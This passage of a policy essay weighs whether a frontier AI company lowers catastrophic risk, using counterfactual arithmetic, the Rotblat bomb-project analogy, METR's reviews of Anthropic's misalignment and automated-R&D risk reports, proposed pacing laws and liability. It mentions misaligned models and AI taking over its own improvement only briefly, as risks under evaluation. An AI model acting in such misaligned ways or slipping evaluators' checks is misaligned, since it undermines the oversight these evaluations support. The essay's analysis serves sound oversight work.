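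The risk estimates don't all have to be accurate. If every risk in the example were a hundred times smaller, the company would still reduce risk, but by a hundredth as much. This helps because estimates of catastrophic risk vary enormously. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic split the danger of a new biological weapon much worse than Covid into three steps. It put the chance that a given group would try to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives one in 200,000 and the high ones one in 500, a 400-fold difference.

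But the ratios between the risks have to be very accurate. In the example, the company's systems are 80% as dangerous as the ones that would replace them, and at 85% the benefit disappears. Evaluators who gave two companies the same tests might agree on which had the better safeguards, but no current test could tell them whether that company's systems were 80% or 85% as dangerous as the other's.

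Suppose someone knew c, r and b exactly, which is a generous assumption, but knew only that s is between 0.8 and 1, t is between 0.2 and 0.8, and a is between 1 and 3. The company might then lower the risk by as much as 3.4 points or raise it by as much as 2.4. If every value in those ranges is equally likely and s, t and a are independent, there is about a 69% chance that the company lowers the risk.

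Reaching the 90% that the UNFCCC demands of projects that qualify on performance would require narrowing the three ranges to roughly 0.86 to 0.94 for s, 0.38 to 0.62 for t, and 1.6 to 2.4 for a. That means knowing s, the share rivals would replace, to within about four percentage points. The best evidence on replacement is the number of days rivals take to match a new model, and nobody knows how to convert that into a share.

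The answer also depends on the baseline. The half-point benefit is measured against a world without the company. Suppose the company had entered two years later, its influence on safety had been worth 1.2 points instead of 1.5, and it had added only half a point of danger by speeding up the race. Its net benefit would then have been 1.7 points, so entering when it did made the world 1.2 points more dangerous than waiting would have.

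A research group that trained no frontier models would have neither the company's dangerous systems nor its effect on the race. If it had even a third of the company's influence on safety, it would lower the risk by the same half point. So the company also has to show that most of its influence depends on being at the frontier. Amodei believes this, but his evidence is his own experience.

A coordinated slowdown is a fair baseline only to the extent that the company could help bring one about. If a slowdown would cut the risk by five points, the company could match its half-point benefit by giving up frontier models and campaigning for a slowdown, provided this made one ten percentage points more likely.

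### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. Late in 1944, it became clear that Germany had abandoned its attempt. Rotblat explained in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", that this ended his reason for being there. He left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

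The threat had faded well before then. In 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists continued with much smaller reactor experiments. So Rotblat's justification was already out of date when he arrived at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, in early 1944. He could not have known this, because he depended on intelligence that others gathered.

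Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and by then the bomb's new purpose was to end the war with Japan. According to Rotblat, the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Some wanted to wait until after the test before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives.

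Rotblat wrote this account 40 years later, and he may have had other motives. The official explanation for his departure was worry about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He described this as a cover story he had agreed to, but the worry was real. His leaving made no visible difference to the project. The case shows how work justified by a rival can continue after the justification stops being true. The scientists had not agreed in advance what evidence about Germany would make them stop, so each had to decide alone, after years of work and with the bomb nearly finished.

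An AI company could decide in advance when to test the claim again. If it builds frontier AI because others are more careless, it could agree to a new test whenever the leading rival's safeguards match its own, a law limits the pace of every company, or its main rivals stop. It could also agree to one after any serious accident involving its own models. Outsiders can observe a change in the law or in a rival's safeguards, whereas Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic loses faith in safe AI depends on the beliefs of people who have a great deal to lose by stopping.

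Outsiders should also decide whether one of these events has happened, because an event won't force a new test if the company can redefine it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for how far AI can automate research before the company must take further steps. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its definition of that kind of threshold in the report METR reviewed. The update may have been an improvement, but Mowshowitz expects any frontier company whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

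### What can evaluators inside a company find out?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October and is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Evaluators with this access are well placed to estimate c, the danger from the company's own systems. They could also check old plans and forecasts to see whether the company really expected to lose money by delaying a model. But evaluators at Anthropic can't see Google's plans, so they can't tell what Google would have done without Anthropic. An evaluator with the same access to several companies could at least compare their safeguards, which would help estimate r. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said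 that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would matter even more for a comparison, because different teams would be working in different companies.

METR's review from 20 October shows how little an outsider can establish with less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

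That finding is about the danger from Anthropic's models and does little to support the comparison with rivals. If Anthropic's models are safe mostly because their abilities are limited, a rival's models with the same abilities might be about as safe. To show that Anthropic is the better builder, evaluators would need to find that its safeguards and training account for much of its models' safety.

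An evaluator can also agree with a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the models, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. A test of the larger claim should also assess whether the claim is true separately from whether the company's argument supports it, since a company could make the world safer without having good evidence that it does.

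Secrecy is harder to deal with. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate reason, because publishing a faster way to train models would increase *a*, the harm an investigator would be trying to measure. But the redactions prevent the public from repeating the calculation. It helps that METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. A second team could also examine the private evidence and publish only whether it reached the same range. Even that might not settle much, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

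Whoever does this work also has to be independent. Gyges points out that METR shares a building with some AI companies' staff and has disclosed strong social ties to people at those companies. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, and it has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ties have not kept it from reporting bad news. But Anthropic chose METR, and offset auditors were most lenient where developers could choose among them.

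### Pacing laws and lawsuits

Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September. First, AI companies would let in embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Under the limits on pace, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

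His November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He wants the law to set a minimum that American states could exceed in most areas.

Members of Congress have made similar proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would each set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three has become law.

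Unlike METR, government evaluators would have access that a company could not withdraw whenever it liked, and the same officials could examine every company. With the power to demand internal schedules and spending plans, they could check whether Google moved up a launch because of Claude, or whether OpenAI adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had. Their findings would be much better evidence about a and t than anyone has now. But these evaluations are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so officials might never study effects on rivals unless the law also required it.

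If a speed limit took effect on a known date, investigators could also compare each company's research, spending and safety work before and after it, much as researchers did with the Russian chemical plants when their rules changed. The comparison would show how companies behave when all of them slow down together, but not what happens when one company disappears and the others carry on at full speed.

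In the United States, investors can sue over a company's false or misleading statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers such statements of material fact in the documents a company files to sell its shares to the public. Rule 10b-5, a general rule against fraud, covers other statements that mislead people who trade the shares. A lawsuit could reveal internal forecasts, including how easily executives thought rivals could replace the company. If executives told investors one thing and the public another, a court might find out which they believed.

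However, a judge would probably treat "the world is safer with us in it" as an opinion. A company is generally liable for an opinion only if it didn't hold that opinion, stated a false fact as part of it, or left out facts whose omission made it misleading. Investors also need a financial loss to sue over, and they wouldn't have one if the company sped up a dangerous race and its share price went up.

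People harmed by AI could bring a different kind of case, claiming that a company failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that new laws should not weaken AI companies' existing liability for such harm. A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. That question is counterfactual, but it concerns only one injury, so a court could hold Anthropic responsible for a cyberattack without deciding whether there would have been more cyberattacks if Anthropic didn't exist.

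### Who has to prove it?

Offset developers have to prove their claims because they want the credits and have the evidence. Both reasons also apply to an AI company, which benefits from a reputation for making the world safer and holds most of the relevant documents. It also asks other people to accept a danger they did not choose. So the company should have to prove that it reduces risk.

The company's defenders can reply that this treats its absence as the safe option, and they are right that its absence could be more dangerous than its presence. But treating whatever exists now as the default would favour whoever acted first. In 2020, Amodei and his co-founders would have had to justify adding a company. Now that it exists, their critics would have to justify removing it, even if the evidence were the same.

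It makes more sense for each side to prove what it asserts. If Anthropic asks the public to trust it because it lowers the total risk, it has to show that it does. If critics ask a government to close Anthropic because that would lower the risk, they have to show that closing it would do so. One side's failure to prove its claim doesn't prove the other side's. In the example with a 69% chance that the company lowers the risk, there is a 31% chance that it doesn't, so neither side would meet a 90% standard.

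The company should still have to give evaluators the evidence for both claims, because critics can't get it anywhere else. If it refuses without a good reason, evaluators could assume the value least favourable to the company.

The same steps apply to a critic's claim. "Anthropic is dangerous" would become something like "if Anthropic stopped training frontier models on 1 January 2027, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 would fall". The critic would then have to accept baselines chosen by outsiders, including one in which rivals take over Anthropic's chips and staff.

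The critic may also have to separate Anthropic's past from its future. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that rivals would have filled only 70% of Anthropic's place if nobody had founded it, and that it has added three points by speeding up the race. With the other numbers from the earlier example, founding Anthropic raised the risk by 2.5 points. But if it closed now, rivals could take over its data centres and might fill 95% of its place. They have also already learned from it and reacted to it, so closing it would undo only part of the harm. If its future effect on the race is one point and its future safety work would lower the risk by one point that nobody else would supply, the answer is

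0.95 × 10 − 8 + 1 − 1 = 1.5

Closing Anthropic would then raise the risk by 1.5 points, even though founding it was a mistake.

A critic could answer that closing would shock governments into acting, and the calculation should include that effect too. If a coordinated slowdown would cut the risk by five points, closing would have to raise the chance of such a slowdown by more than 30 percentage points to outweigh the 1.5 points. The critic should write down an estimate of that increase beforehand, along with predictions about smaller events. For example, critics who think Anthropic drives the race could predict that when Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI and Google will spend less on training or launch later than planned. If the rivals' internal plans don't change over several such delays, the critics should lower their estimate of *a*.

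The critic should also say how long the claim is meant to hold. If open-weight models catch up with Claude, closing Anthropic could push more of its customers to systems that nobody can monitor, which would make the closure more dangerous than when the critic proposed it.
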